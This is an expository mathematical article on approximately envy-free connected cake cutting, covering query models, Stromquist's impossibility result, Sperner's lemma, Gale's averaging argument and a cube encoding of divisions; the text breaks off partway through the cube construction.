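# Approximately envy-free cake cutting by topology: choices on a grid, root-finding and Hall's theorem

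## The problem: one interval each, and almost no envy

Cake cutting is the part of fair-division theory that studies how to split one resource among people who value its parts differently. The "cake" can be anything that varies from place to place and can be cut at any point, such as a strip of land, a day on a shared machine or a stretch of broadcast time. Hugo Steinhaus introduced the problem in 1948 and asked for proportional shares, which give each of n people at least 1/n of the cake by her own valuation. Ten years later George Gamow and Marvin Stern popularised a stricter requirement called envy-freeness, under which nobody prefers another person's share to her own. Two people can achieve envy-freeness by the old method of cut and choose, in which one cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally and the other takes the piece he prefers.

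With three or more people, it matters whether each share is in one piece. Someone who wants to build on her land, or run a long experiment, has little use for a dozen small, scattered pieces, so it is natural to require that each person get one unbroken interval. Under mild conditions, an envy-free division of this kind always exists. Finding one by asking people about their preferences is much harder, and for three or more people only an approximation is possible. One method asks everyone for a favourite piece at many trial divisions, arranged in a grid, and treats the number of votes for each piece as the value of a continuous function. Where a suitable version of that function is close to zero, demand for the pieces is close to balanced, and Hall's theorem on matchings then guarantees an assignment with little envy. *Computing Approximate Roots of Monotone Functions* (Hollender, Lawrence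 and Segal-Halevi, 2024) sets out the method in a general form.

### The cake and the agents' values

Let the cake be the interval [0,1] and let n agents share it. A connected division uses n − 1 cuts, ordered from left to right, to split the cake into n intervals, called pieces, and gives each agent one piece. For example, cuts at 0.2 and 0.5 produce the pieces [0, 0.2], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], which can be assigned to the three agents in any order. Two cuts may coincide, which leaves an empty piece between them.

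Agent i values the interval from a to b at v_i(a,b), with v_i(a,a) = 0 for an empty piece. This value does not depend on where the other cuts fall. The division is envy-free when v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for all i and j, where A_i is agent i's piece.

The method's first assumption about these functions is continuity, which means that moving an endpoint slightly changes the value only slightly. A cherry at the single point 0.4 would violate this assumption, because moving a cut past 0.4 would shift the cherry's whole value from one piece to the next at once.

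An agent has hungry preferences if in every division she has a favourite piece that is not empty. Someone who cares only about the stretch [0, 0.1] is hungry in this sense, because some piece always contains part of that stretch. Someone who regards the whole cake as a burden, such as a strip of contaminated land, is not hungry, because she would rather have an empty piece. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, use "hungry" more strictly, only for agents who give a positive value to every interval of positive length. Their definition excludes the agent who cares only about [0, 0.1].

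An agent has monotone preferences if she never values an interval less than a smaller interval inside it. This fails for a landowner whose upkeep costs grow faster than her income. If she values a plot of length ℓ at ℓ(1 − ℓ), for instance, half the cake is worth 1/4 to her and the whole cake is worth nothing. Monotonicity implies hunger in the weaker sense, because every interval contains the empty interval, which is worth zero. An empty piece can therefore at best tie with a non-empty one.

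The last assumption puts a number on continuity. A value function has Lipschitz constant L if, for all endpoints,

|v_i(a,b) − v_i(a′,b′)| ≤ L(|a − a′| + |b − b′|).

Moving one endpoint by a distance d then changes the interval's value by at most Ld. If an agent values every interval at its length, L = 1. If an agent's total value of 1 is spread evenly over [0, 0.01], L = 100, and cuts in that region have to be 100 times as precise.

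Much of the literature assumes additive values, a narrower class in which an interval is worth the sum of its parts, no part has negative worth, no single point has any worth, and the whole cake is worth 1. Additivity in this sense implies continuity, monotonicity and hunger, but not a finite Lipschitz constant. For example, the values given by v(0,t) = √t are additive, but the first piece of length h is worth √h, or 1/√h per unit of length, which grows without limit as h shrinks. Conversely, if an astronomer values a telescope slot of length ℓ at ℓ², her values satisfy all four assumptions, with L = 2, but are not additive, because two separate half-days are worth half as much to her in total as one full day.

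### Questions, and why no finite number of them is enough

A cake-cutting algorithm can learn about the agents' value functions only through two kinds of query. In an evaluation query, it gives agent i an interval [a,b] and receives the value v_i(a,b). In a cut query, it gives agent i a starting point a and a target t, and receives a point b at which v_i(a,b) reaches t. This is the Robertson–Webb model, named after Jack Robertson and William Webb. Cut and choose takes one cut query, to find the point that splits the cake in half for the first agent, and one evaluation query, to find the second agent's value for the left piece. The usual complexity measure counts only queries, no matter how much arithmetic the algorithm does between them.

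For three or more agents this model runs into a wall. Stromquist (2008), in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols*, proved that no protocol that always stops after finitely many questions can always find an exactly envy-free connected division. This holds even if nobody can bound the number of questions in advance, and even for additive values. The proof starts from three agents whose values leave no freedom at all. For two particular points x < y, they value the three pieces like this:

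| Agent | [0, x] | [x, y] | [y, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Every agent's value per unit of length also stays strictly between √2/2 and √2 throughout the cake, so any two agents disagree about the relative worth of two strips by a factor of less than four. With cuts at x and y, giving the pieces from left to right to A, B, C is envy-free, and so is giving them to C, A, B.

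No other pair of cuts works. If the middle piece grows, A and B will both accept only that piece. If it shrinks, everyone prefers some other piece. If both cuts move to the right, A and C prefer the left piece to the right one, so B has to take the right piece. She will do so only if she values the strip gained by the left piece at least twice as much as the strip lost by the right piece. Because of the limits on the densities, the gained strip must then be worth more than half the lost one to A and to C. A short calculation shows that both of them then strictly prefer the left piece to the middle one, so no one is left to take the middle piece. Moving both cuts to the left fails by symmetry.

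The protocol therefore has to mark x and y exactly, but an adversary can keep moving them. Whenever an agent's answer is about to produce a mark at x or y, the adversary keeps her value function and changes the other two, but only in tiny neighbourhoods of x and y that contain no earlier mark. The new system is still rigid and every earlier answer remains true, but the required cuts now lie somewhere else. If the neighbourhoods shrink fast enough, the functions converge to a rigid system on which the protocol never marks the right points. Stromquist compares the task with guessing an arbitrary real number when the only replies are "too high" and "too low".

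It matters here both that each share is a single interval and that the whole cake is divided. If shares may consist of several separate intervals, an exact protocol exists, and *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) reduces the number of queries it needs for additive values to O(n⁶ log n). That bound depends only on the number of agents, n, whereas with one interval each, no finite number of queries is always enough, even for three agents.

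Leaving some cake undivided also helps. *Waste Makes Haste* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann, 2016) gives an exactly envy-free protocol for three agents that uses at most 54 queries and may discard some of the cake. Each agent gets a single interval that they value at no less than a third of the whole cake. A protocol that must hand out the whole cake in single intervals has to allow a little envy.

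### Two ways to be almost envy-free

One can measure the leftover envy in value or in distance. A division is ε-envy-free if no agent values another piece at more than ε above her own:

v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) − ε for all i and j.

A division is r-near envy-free if, for each agent separately, moving the cuts by at most r would remove her envy. One agent may need the first cut further right and another may need it further left, so there may be no single division within distance r that satisfies everybody. The distance version is easy to interpret for land, since neighbours who don't mind a boundary shifting by a millimetre can set r to a millimetre.

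Suppose an agent values pieces by their length and holds the left piece when the cuts are at 0.33 and 0.67. Her piece has length 0.33 and the middle piece has length 0.34, so she envies the middle piece by 0.01. Moving each cut by 1/300, to 1/3 and 2/3, removes the envy, and no smaller movement does. For her, the division is both 0.01-envy-free and (1/300)-near envy-free.

A Lipschitz constant turns a guarantee in distance into a guarantee in value. Let an agent hold piece A in an r-near envy-free division, and let B be any other piece. By definition some movement of the cuts by at most r turns A and B into pieces A′ and B′ with v(A′) ≥ v(B′). Both endpoints of a piece may move, each by at most r, so the value of each piece changes by at most 2Lr. Hence

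v(B) ≤ v(B′) + 2Lr ≤ v(A′) + 2Lr ≤ v(A) + 4Lr,

and the envy is at most 4Lr. To guarantee an envy of at most ε, it is enough to find an r-near division with r = ε/(4L). Hollender and colleagues state the same link without the constant, as O(Lr). The constant can be a little smaller for pieces at the ends of the cake, whose outer endpoints never move. With three pieces every pair includes at least one end piece, and the bound becomes 3Lr. In the example above, 3Lr is exactly 0.01.

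The reverse implication fails, because a small ε does not guarantee a small r when an agent's values are flat near the cuts. Suppose the cake is cut at 0.5 into two pieces, and an agent places no value on the part between 0.4 and 0.6. She spreads a value of 0.495 evenly over the cake to the left of that gap and 0.505 evenly over the cake to its right. If she holds the left piece, her envy is only 0.01, but the cut has to move past 0.6 before her piece gains any value.

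### What accuracy costs

If a little envy is acceptable, finitely many queries suffice, and the question is how fast their number grows as ε shrinks. A crude method works for all additive values. In *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, Brânzei and Nisan (2017) have every agent mark the cake into cells worth a small fraction of ε to her. The cake between two neighbouring marks is then worth almost nothing to anyone, so shifting the cuts of an exact envy-free division to the nearest marks adds little envy. The marks provide enough information about the values for the algorithm to find suitable cuts among them without further queries. The method takes O(n/ε) queries, so each further decimal digit of accuracy requires ten times as many.

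Bisection needs far fewer queries where it applies. Suppose an agent with monotone values and L = 1 answers only evaluation queries, and the algorithm must find the point where the left part of the cake reaches half of its total value to her. It queries the value of the whole cake and then of [0, 1/2], keeps the half that must contain the point, queries the value of the cake up to the midpoint of that half, and so on. Ten halvings leave an interval shorter than 1/1000, and twenty leave one shorter than a millionth. Since L = 1, any point in the interval misses the target value by at most the interval's length. The number of queries therefore grows like log(1/ε), and each further decimal digit takes three or four more. Without a known L this argument fails, because all of an agent's value could lie in a stretch too narrow for the queries to locate. This is why results that use only evaluation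 queries assume a Lipschitz constant, while results that use cut queries can often do without one.

The table shows how different rates of growth behave, with logarithms to base 2 and constant factors left out.

| Rate of growth | ε = 1/1000 | ε = one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| log(1/ε) | 10 | 20 |
| log²(1/ε) | 99 | 397 |
| log³(1/ε) | 990 | 7,918 |
| 1/ε | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| (1/ε)² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

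When ε is 1/1000, the cube of log(1/ε) is barely smaller than 1/ε. When ε is one millionth, it is smaller by a factor of about 126, and the gap keeps widening as ε shrinks. In *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents*, Hollender and Rubinstein (2023) call an algorithm efficient only if its number of queries is polylogarithmic, meaning bounded by a fixed power of log(1/ε). Whether such an algorithm exists depends on the number of agents and on the assumptions about their values.

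### Groups, and Hall's marriage theorem

The same questions make sense when several agents share a piece. In a group division, the number of groups m and their sizes k_1, ..., k_m are fixed in advance, with k_1 + ... + k_m = n. The task is to cut the cake into m intervals and assign k_j agents to piece j so that every agent likes her own group's piece at least as much as any other piece. For example, nine volunteers might have to cover a day at a shelter in three shifts, with two people on the first, three on the second and four on the third. A solution must specify who works each shift and when the shifts begin and end. An agent cannot envy members of her own group, since they all have the same piece. With m = n and every k_j equal to 1, this is the original problem. The definitions of ε-envy-free and r-near envy-free apply unchanged.

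In either version, an algorithm eventually has to determine, from the pieces each agent would accept, whether everyone can get an acceptable piece at the same time. The agents and pieces form the two sides of a bipartite graph, with a line between an agent and each piece that she accepts. A perfect matching is a choice of lines that pairs every agent with a piece of her own. Hall's marriage theorem, which Philip Hall proved in 1935, states that n agents and n pieces have a perfect matching if and only if, for every set of k agents, at least k pieces are each acceptable to at least one of them.

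Let A accept pieces 1 and 2, B only piece 1, and C pieces 2 and 3. Each agent alone accepts at least one piece. A and B together accept two, A and C accept three, B and C accept three, and all three agents together accept three. The graph passes the test, and the matching gives piece 1 to B, piece 2 to A and piece 3 to C. Now let A and B both accept only piece 1, while C accepts all three. Every agent still accepts some piece, and every piece is still acceptable to some agent, but A and B together accept only one piece, so the test fails and at least one of them cannot get an acceptable piece.

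The second graph shows that the condition is necessary. To see why it is also sufficient, suppose that a largest possible matching leaves some agent out. Starting from her, we collect the pieces she accepts, then the agents who hold those pieces, then the pieces those agents accept, and so on until we find nothing new. If we ever reached a piece that nobody holds, we could pass pieces back along the chain and match one more agent, which contradicts the choice of a largest matching. So every collected piece is held by a collected agent. Since the first agent holds no piece, the collection contains one more agent than pieces. It also includes every piece that its agents accept, so it violates Hall's condition.

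For groups, it is easier to apply the test to sets of pieces. We replace piece j with k_j identical copies, one for each place in its group, so that there are as many copies as agents. An assignment with the prescribed group sizes then exists if and only if, for every set I of pieces, the number of agents who accept at least one piece in I is at least the sum of k_j over all j in I. For instance, if three groups have sizes 2, 3 and 4, at least five of the nine agents must accept the first or the second piece.

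## Why an envy-free division exists: labelled triangles and averaged choices

Hall's theorem tests whether a given division has an envy-free assignment, but it does not show that such a division exists. Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall proved independently in 1980 that one always does, for any number of agents, provided that the agents are hungry and have closed preferences. An agent has closed preferences if a piece that is among her favourites in every division of a converging sequence is also among her favourites in the limit. Continuous value functions guarantee this. Values need not be additive or monotone, and *How to Cut a Cake Fairly* (Stromquist, 1980) even lets the value of a piece depend on where the other cuts are.

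Two later proofs are simpler and come closer to an algorithm. Both use a grid of trial divisions. In one, a single agent judges each division. In the other, every agent judges every division, and the proof averages their choices.

### Divisions as points of a triangle

We can describe a division into n pieces by the lengths x_1, ..., x_n of the pieces from left to right. The lengths are at least 0 and sum to 1, so the possible lists form a simplex, which is a line segment for two pieces, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. For example, cuts at 0.2 and 0.5 correspond to the point (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) of the triangle. Piece 1 is the whole cake at the corner (1, 0, 0) and is empty on the opposite side, where x_1 = 0. Inside the triangle, no piece is empty.

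We make a grid by dividing each side of the triangle into N equal parts and joining the division points with lines parallel to the sides. These lines cut the triangle into N² small triangles, or cells. At every grid point the three lengths are multiples of 1/N, and moving to a neighbouring grid point transfers a length of 1/N from one piece to another.

### Sperner's lemma

Suppose every grid point has a label 1, 2 or 3, chosen arbitrarily except that a point where piece i is empty never has label i. Then the corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) must have labels 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and only two labels can appear on each side. Sperner's lemma, which Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928, states that some cell then has three different labels at its corners. The number of such cells is odd.

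In *Rental Harmony*, Su (1999) proves the lemma by treating the triangle as a house and its cells as rooms. A door is an edge of a room with label 1 at one end and label 2 at the other. Outside doors can occur only on the side where piece 3 is empty, because each of the other sides lacks label 1 or label 2. The labels along that side are all 1s and 2s, starting with 1 at one corner and ending with 2 at the other. They must switch between 1 and 2 an odd number of times, so the house has an odd number of outside doors.

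A room with labels 1, 2 and 3 has exactly one door. A room with labels 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two, and every other room has none. Suppose you enter the house by an outside door. If the room has all three labels, you stop. If not, it has one other door, so you go through it and continue in the same way. You can never come back to an earlier room, because you have already used both of its doors. Since the number of rooms is finite, the walk ends either in a room with all three labels or outside the house.

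A walk that enters from outside and leaves again uses two outside doors. The number of outside doors is odd, so an odd number of them, and therefore at least one, lead to a room with all three labels. Any such rooms that can't be reached from outside come in pairs, because a walk that starts in one ends in another. The total number of rooms with all three labels is therefore odd.

The lemma holds in every dimension, with n labels for n pieces. For four pieces, the rooms are small tetrahedra, and a door is a face with labels 1, 2 and 3. All outside doors lie on the face where piece 4 is empty, and by the lemma for triangles there is an odd number of them. The same walk then completes the proof. The lemma in each higher dimension follows in the same way from the lemma one dimension below.

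### The Simmons–Su procedure: an owner for every grid point

Forest Simmons saw in 1980 how to apply the lemma to a cake, and Su published the argument. Every grid point gets an owner, one of the n agents, so that the n corners of each cell have n different owners. Each owner then chooses a piece from the division at each of her points, and the number of that piece becomes the point's label. A hungry owner can always choose a piece that is not empty, so no point where piece i is empty gets label i. By Sperner's lemma, some cell has n different labels. Its corners also have n different owners, so the n agents have chosen n different pieces at n almost identical divisions.

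For three agents, we can easily distribute the owners over the triangular grid by hand. For more agents, Su starts from the whole simplex and repeatedly subdivides every cell at the centres of its edges, faces and interior. The owner of a new point depends on whether it is the centre of an edge, of a face, and so on. The cells become long and thin. In a triangle, one round of subdivision turns each cell into six but guarantees only that the longest edge shrinks by a third. Halving the step of the triangular grid turns each cell into only four and halves every edge.

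Deng, Qi and Saberi (2009), in *On the Complexity of Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, avoid thin cells by using a triangulation due to Harold Kuhn, which is easiest to picture in terms of the cuts. Start from a grid division and move each of the n − 1 cuts one grid step to the right, one after another, in any order that never makes two cuts cross. The starting division and the n − 1 divisions that follow are the corners of one cell. For three pieces, this construction gives exactly the triangular grid. If we measure lengths in grid steps, so that they are whole numbers with sum N, the number of a point's owner is

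x_1 + 2x_2 + ... + nx_n (modulo n),

the remainder when we divide the sum by n. Deng and colleagues number the pieces from 0 instead of 1, which only permutes the owners.

The rule works because moving the cut between pieces i and i + 1 one step to the right adds one unit to piece i and takes one from piece i + 1, which changes the sum by i − (i + 1) = −1. The n corners of a cell therefore have n consecutive sums, which leave n different remainders.

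Suppose A, B and C divide a cake made of five stretches of equal length. The table gives their values, which are spread evenly within each stretch.

| Agent | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With N = 5, the grid has 21 points. A owns the points with remainder 0, B those with remainder 1 and C those with remainder 2. We start at the corner (5, 0, 0), which must have label 1, and go along the side where piece 3 is empty until we find a door.

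| Lengths in fifths | Sum | Owner | Her values for pieces 1, 2, 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 6 | A | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1 |
| (3, 2, 0) | 7 | B | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1 |
| (2, 3, 0) | 8 | C | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 9 | A | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1 |
| (1, 3, 1) | 10 | B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 2 |
| (1, 2, 2) | 11 | C | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 3 |

The label changes between (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0), so there is a door between these points. The room behind it has its third corner at (2, 2, 1), where A answers 1. The other door of that room leads to a room with a new corner at (1, 3, 1). The next door leads to a room with a new corner at (1, 2, 2), where C answers 3, and the walk ends there after six questions.

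At the corners of the last cell, A chose piece 1, B chose piece 2 and C chose piece 3. These choices are all different, so each agent gets the piece they chose.

We can choose any corner of the cell as the final division. Each cut moves by at most 1/N between corners, so the chosen division is within 1/N of the one at which each agent chose her piece. It is therefore r-near envy-free with r = 1/N. With Lipschitz constant L, a grid with N ≥ 4L/ε is fine enough for an ε-envy-free division. A grid of fifths is too coarse to guarantee little envy. With cuts at 0.2 and 0.6, A and B each envy another piece by 0.1. With cuts at 0.4 and 0.8, B's envy is 0.3.

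Taking limits shows that an exactly envy-free division exists. Repeating the procedure with finer and finer grids gives a sequence of ever smaller cells, each with n different labels. Since the simplex is closed and bounded, some subsequence of these cells shrinks to a single division. There are only n! ways to assign n pieces to n agents, so at least one assignment occurs infinitely often in the subsequence. In the cells with that assignment, each agent chose the same piece every time, at divisions that converge to the limit. Because her preferences are closed, she still likes that piece best at the limit. This proof gives no way to compute the division.

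### Averaging everyone's choices

Stromquist's original proof uses regions instead of labels. For each piece i, he considers the set of divisions at which at least one agent strictly prefers piece i to every other piece. If these n regions cover the simplex, then some division lies in all of them, by a version of the Knaster-Kuratowski-Mazurkiewicz (KKM) covering theorem. At that division every piece is some agent's only favourite, and since there are as many agents as pieces, every agent can have her favourite.

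This fails if at some division every agent is undecided between two or more pieces, because no region contains that division. Agents with identical preferences always produce such divisions. Stromquist removes them by altering the preferences slightly. For each agent, he cuts the space of divisions into small boxes and gives her one favourite piece in each box. The walls between the boxes are offset by an irrational number that differs from agent to agent. A division at which every agent is still undecided would have to lie on a wall for all n agents at once, which would require n different cuts, but a division has only n − 1. As the boxes shrink, the solutions for the altered preferences converge to a solution for the true ones.

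According to *Lower bounds on the number of envy-free divisions* (2025), Woodall's 1980 work also proved a stronger theorem, in which one agent's preferences can remain secret. For n agents, there is a division that can be chosen without any information about the secretive agent such that, whichever piece she takes, the others can each take one of the remaining pieces without envy. Cut and choose is the case n = 2, since the cutter does not need to know the other agent's preferences.

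David Gale's 1984 averaging argument handles ties without altering anyone's preferences and gives a short proof of Woodall's stronger theorem. Gale devised it for markets in which people exchange goods. Igarashi and Meunier, in *Envy-free division of multi-layered cakes* (2021), credit Asada, Frick and colleagues, in *Fair division and generalizations of Sperner- and KKM-type results* (2017), with first using it for envy-free cake cutting. Su had proved the cake theorem without knowing Gale's equivalent result.

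At every grid point, each agent names a favourite non-empty piece. Let h_i be the fraction of agents who name piece i. These fractions sum to 1, so h = (h_1, ..., h_n) is a point of the simplex. Interpolating h linearly between the corners of each cell gives a continuous map from the simplex to itself. Where piece i is empty, no agent names it, so h_i = 0. Hence h maps each side of the simplex into itself.

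Such a map must reach the centre c = (1/n, ..., 1/n), where average demand is the same for every piece. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a simplex to itself leaves at least one point in place. Suppose h never takes the value c. For each point x, let q(x) be the point where the ray from h(x) through c leaves the simplex. Then q is a continuous map from the simplex to itself, so some x satisfies q(x) = x. This x lies on some side of the simplex, and h(x) lies on the same side. The segment from h(x) to x therefore stays in that side, but it also passes through c, which is in the interior, a contradiction.

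At a point where h = c, the agents' demands for each piece sum to 1. These demands can be fractional, because an agent who names piece 1 at one corner of the cell and piece 2 at another contributes a fraction to each. If we write the fractions in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each piece, every row and column sums to 1. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, or by Hall's theorem, we can match all agents to different pieces using only positive entries. Each agent then gets a piece that she named at some corner of the cell. Taking limits as before gives an exactly envy-free division.

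The cell that the walk found for A, B and C happens to contain a point of equal demand. If all three agents answer at all three corners, their choices are:

| Lengths in fifths | A | B | C | Average demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) |
| (1, 3, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 2, 2) | 2 | 3 | 3 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) |

Halfway between the corners in the top and bottom rows, the cuts are at 0.3 and 0.7 and the average demand is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A's demand is split equally between pieces 1 and 2, B's between pieces 1 and 3, and C's between pieces 2 and 3. This allows two matchings. If A takes piece 2, B piece 1 and C piece 3, nobody envies anyone. If A takes piece 1, B piece 3 and C piece 2, B and C each have an envy of 0.05. Under the owners' labels, B got piece 2, which happens in neither matching.

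To keep one agent's preferences secret, Asada and colleagues average the choices of only the other n − 1 agents. At a point of equal average demand, each piece then has a total demand of (n − 1)/n. They add a row to the demand table for the secretive agent, with the entry 1/n for every piece, so that all rows and columns again sum to 1. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the table is a weighted average of perfect matchings. Since all her entries are positive, each piece goes to her in at least one of these matchings. She can therefore choose first, and whichever piece she takes, one of the matchings assigns the remaining pieces to the other agents.

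*Lower bounds on the number of envy-free divisions* also describes a counterpart to this theorem, with n + 1 agents for n pieces. There is a division such that, whichever agent leaves, the rest can share the pieces without envy. This also follows by averaging. At a point of equal demand, any k pieces have a total demand of k(n + 1)/n, or k + k/n. The departing agent contributes at most 1, so the remaining demand is more than k − 1. Each remaining agent contributes at most 1, so at least k of them want one of the k pieces, and Hall's condition holds.

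### What each method needs and what it gives

Both methods rest on the same assumptions and require agents only to point to a favourite piece. Using owners requires one question per grid point, and the walk visits only some of the points. Averaging requires n questions per grid point and then a matching step, but it gives more freedom in choosing the assignment, as the two matchings in the example show, and it covers the cases with a secretive or a departing agent.

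A lemma that Ravindra Bapat proved in 1989 lies between the two methods. Every agent labels every grid point, and each agent's labels satisfy Sperner's condition separately. Bapat showed that we can assign each agent a different corner of some cell so that their labels at those corners are all different. Asada and colleagues note that his proof yields at least n! combinations of a cell and an ordering of its corners. Su assigns each grid point an owner in advance and counts only the owner's label there, so Sperner's original lemma is enough.

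Averaging has a clear advantage when n agents are divided into m groups, because a cell has only m corners, too few to give each agent her own. The averaged map works without change, since the proof with Brouwer's theorem shows that it reaches every interior point of the simplex, not only the centre. One such point is (k_1/n, ..., k_m/n), where the demand for piece j is exactly k_j, the size of its group. Igarashi and Meunier attribute the existence theorem for groups of any prescribed sizes to Segal-Halevi and Suksompong. Averaging also turns the search for a division into the search for a zero of a continuous function, demand minus group size, which the grid method uses.

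### Agents who would rather have nothing

Both proofs use hunger only on the boundary of the simplex, where it ensures that nobody chooses an empty piece. Segal-Halevi (2017), in *Fairly Dividing a Cake after Some Parts Were Burnt in the Oven*, asked what happens if some parts of the cake have negative value to some agents. If an agent's values are additive and she values the whole cake positively, she is still hungry, because every division has at least one piece worth more than nothing to her. If every part is bad for everyone, Su's method still works after a change in the labelling. The difficult case is an agent who likes some parts of the cake but dislikes it as a whole. At the corner (1, 0, 0), she prefers the empty piece 2 or piece 3 to the whole cake, so Sperner's condition fails.

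If the agents may throw some of the cake away, a solution still exists for every n, in which some agents get nothing, some pieces go to nobody, and everyone is content. Avvakumov and Karasev (2019) derive this from Gale's theorem in *Envy-free division using mapping degree*. The question is harder if every piece must go to someone. Meunier and Zerbib (2018), in *Envy-free cake division without assuming the players prefer nonempty pieces*, point out that no solution exists if the cake is poisoned and everyone always insists on getting nothing. They therefore assume that an agent who faces n non-empty pieces must choose one of them. This holds automatically with value functions, since such a division contains no empty piece to choose.

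A symmetry condition can replace hunger. The points (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2) describe the same physical division, with a cut at 0.8 and one empty piece. An agent who wants the empty piece at one of these points must also want it at the other two, although its number changes from 3 to 2 to 1. Without some such condition the theorem is false. For example, if three agents always choose piece 1, empty or not, no division gives all three a piece they want. These agents violate the symmetry because they want the left-hand slice at (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the empty piece at (0, 0.8, 0.2).

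Whether the symmetry is enough depends on the prime factorization of n, the number of agents. Segal-Halevi proved that an envy-free division exists for three agents and conjectured that one exists for every n. Meunier and Zerbib proved existence for four agents and for every prime n. Avvakumov and Karasev then proved that an envy-free division always exists if n is a prime power, and that for every other n there are preferences that admit none. Six is the smallest number of agents for which existence can fail.

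Avvakumov and Karasev count how many times the averaged map wraps the boundary of the simplex round the centre. For three agents this is a winding number, the number of times a closed curve in the plane goes round a given point. If the count is not zero, the map must reach the centre somewhere. For the identity map the count is 1. They gradually deform the identity map into the demand map while preserving the symmetry. The count can change only when the image of a boundary point passes through the centre, and by symmetry the images of all points that describe the same division pass through it at the same moment. If k pieces are non-empty, there are C(n, k) such points, one for each way to choose k positions out of n.

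When n is a power of a prime p, every C(n, k) with 0 < k < n is a multiple of p. For n = 4, the coefficients are 4, 6 and 4, all even. The count starts at 1 and changes only by multiples of p, so it can never be 0. The symmetry holds on the boundary faces but does not carry over to whole neighbourhoods of the points, so Avvakumov and Karasev split each neighbourhood into parts and add up fractional contributions to show that the total change is still a multiple of p.

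For n = 6 the coefficients are 6, 15, 20, 15 and 6, which have no common factor, and 1 + 20 − 15 − 6 = 0, so divisibility no longer rules out a count of zero. For every n that is not a prime power, Avvakumov and Karasev construct a map that has the required symmetry but misses the centre. They then give all n agents the same preferences: each chooses the piece with the largest coordinate of the map. Agents with identical preferences can avoid envy only if all n pieces tie, which would require the map to reach the centre.

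A second proof for prime powers combines Gale's averaging with Volovikov's 1996 generalisation of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from a sphere to a plane takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. Volovikov's theorem replaces the pairs of opposite points with the orbits of a larger group of symmetries whose size is a power of a prime. Jojić, Panina and Živaljević introduced this approach to cake cutting, and *Envy-free division via configuration spaces* (2021) develops it further for several assumptions about empty pieces.

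The counterexamples use general choice functions, under which an agent's favourite piece may depend on the entire division. Avvakumov and Karasev do not derive these choices from values v_i(a,b) that depend only on the interval, so the counterexamples do not show that existence fails for six agents with such values.

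## Turning choices on a grid into a continuous function

Averaging shows that a division with balanced demand exists, but searching for it by bisection is awkward on the simplex. Bisection changes one variable and holds the others fixed, while the lengths of the pieces must sum to 1, so changing one length changes at least one other. Hollender and colleagues therefore describe divisions by points of a cube, whose coordinates vary independently. For d + 1 pieces, they build a continuous function f from the cube [0,1]^d to d-dimensional space. It is zero where the interpolated demand for every piece equals the number of agents who should receive that piece. If the agents have monotone preferences, f also moves in a known direction when certain variables increase, a property that a fast search relies on. The construction generalises one that Igarashi and Meunier devised for three pieces.

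### Divisions as points of a cube

A division into d + 1 pieces has d cuts. The point x = (x_1, ..., x_d) stands for the division whose i-th cut is at

c_i = max(x_1, ..., x_i).

For a point (x_1, …, x_d), cut i is at c_i, the largest of x_1, …, x_i. Piece i runs from c_{i−1} to c_i, with c_0 = 0 and c_{d+1} = 1. Taking the maximum keeps the cuts in order for any coordinates. The point (0.25, 0.75) gives cuts at 0.25 and 0.75, while (0.5, 0.25) puts both cuts at 0.5 and leaves piece 2 empty.

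Every connected division occurs, because we can use the positions of its cuts as coordinates. Divisions with an empty piece can occur many times. For example, (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) all put both cuts at 0.5. Piece i is empty whenever x_i is no larger than some earlier coordinate. All the pieces are non-empty only where the coordinates strictly increase. This region is 1/d! of the cube, which is half of the square for three pieces and a sixth of the cube for four. The repetition is harmless because nearby points still give nearby divisions. If no coordinate changes by more than r, no cut moves by more than r.

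With the maximum, raising x_i either changes nothing or enlarges piece i and no other piece. Sorting the coordinates would also keep the cuts in order, but which piece a coordinate enlarges would then depend on its rank. For example, with x_2 = 0.5, raising x_1 from 0.25 to 0.5 would enlarge piece 1, but raising it further would enlarge piece 2. With the maximum, raising x_1 past 0.5 still enlarges piece 1.

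Igarashi and Meunier arrived at this encoding for d = 2 from a cake with two layers. In their square, x_1 is the position of a short knife, which cuts only the top layer, and x_2 is the position of a long knife, which cuts both. The short knife has priority, so the other cut in the top layer falls at the larger of the two positions. When the bottom layer is empty, this gives an ordinary cake with cuts at x_1 and max(x_1, x_2).

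### Favourites and ties

A grid divides the cube into small cubes, or cells, of side r, where 1/r is a whole number. The corners of the cells are the grid points. At each grid point, every agent evaluates the d + 1 pieces and names a non-empty piece that she values most. If there are several such pieces, she chooses among them consistently, for example by taking the one with the lowest index.

The first rule matters because an empty piece can tie with a hungry agent's favourite non-empty piece. For example, an agent may get no value from any piece of length 1/2 or less. If both cuts are at 1/2, she values all three pieces at zero, and the first rule prevents her from naming the empty one.

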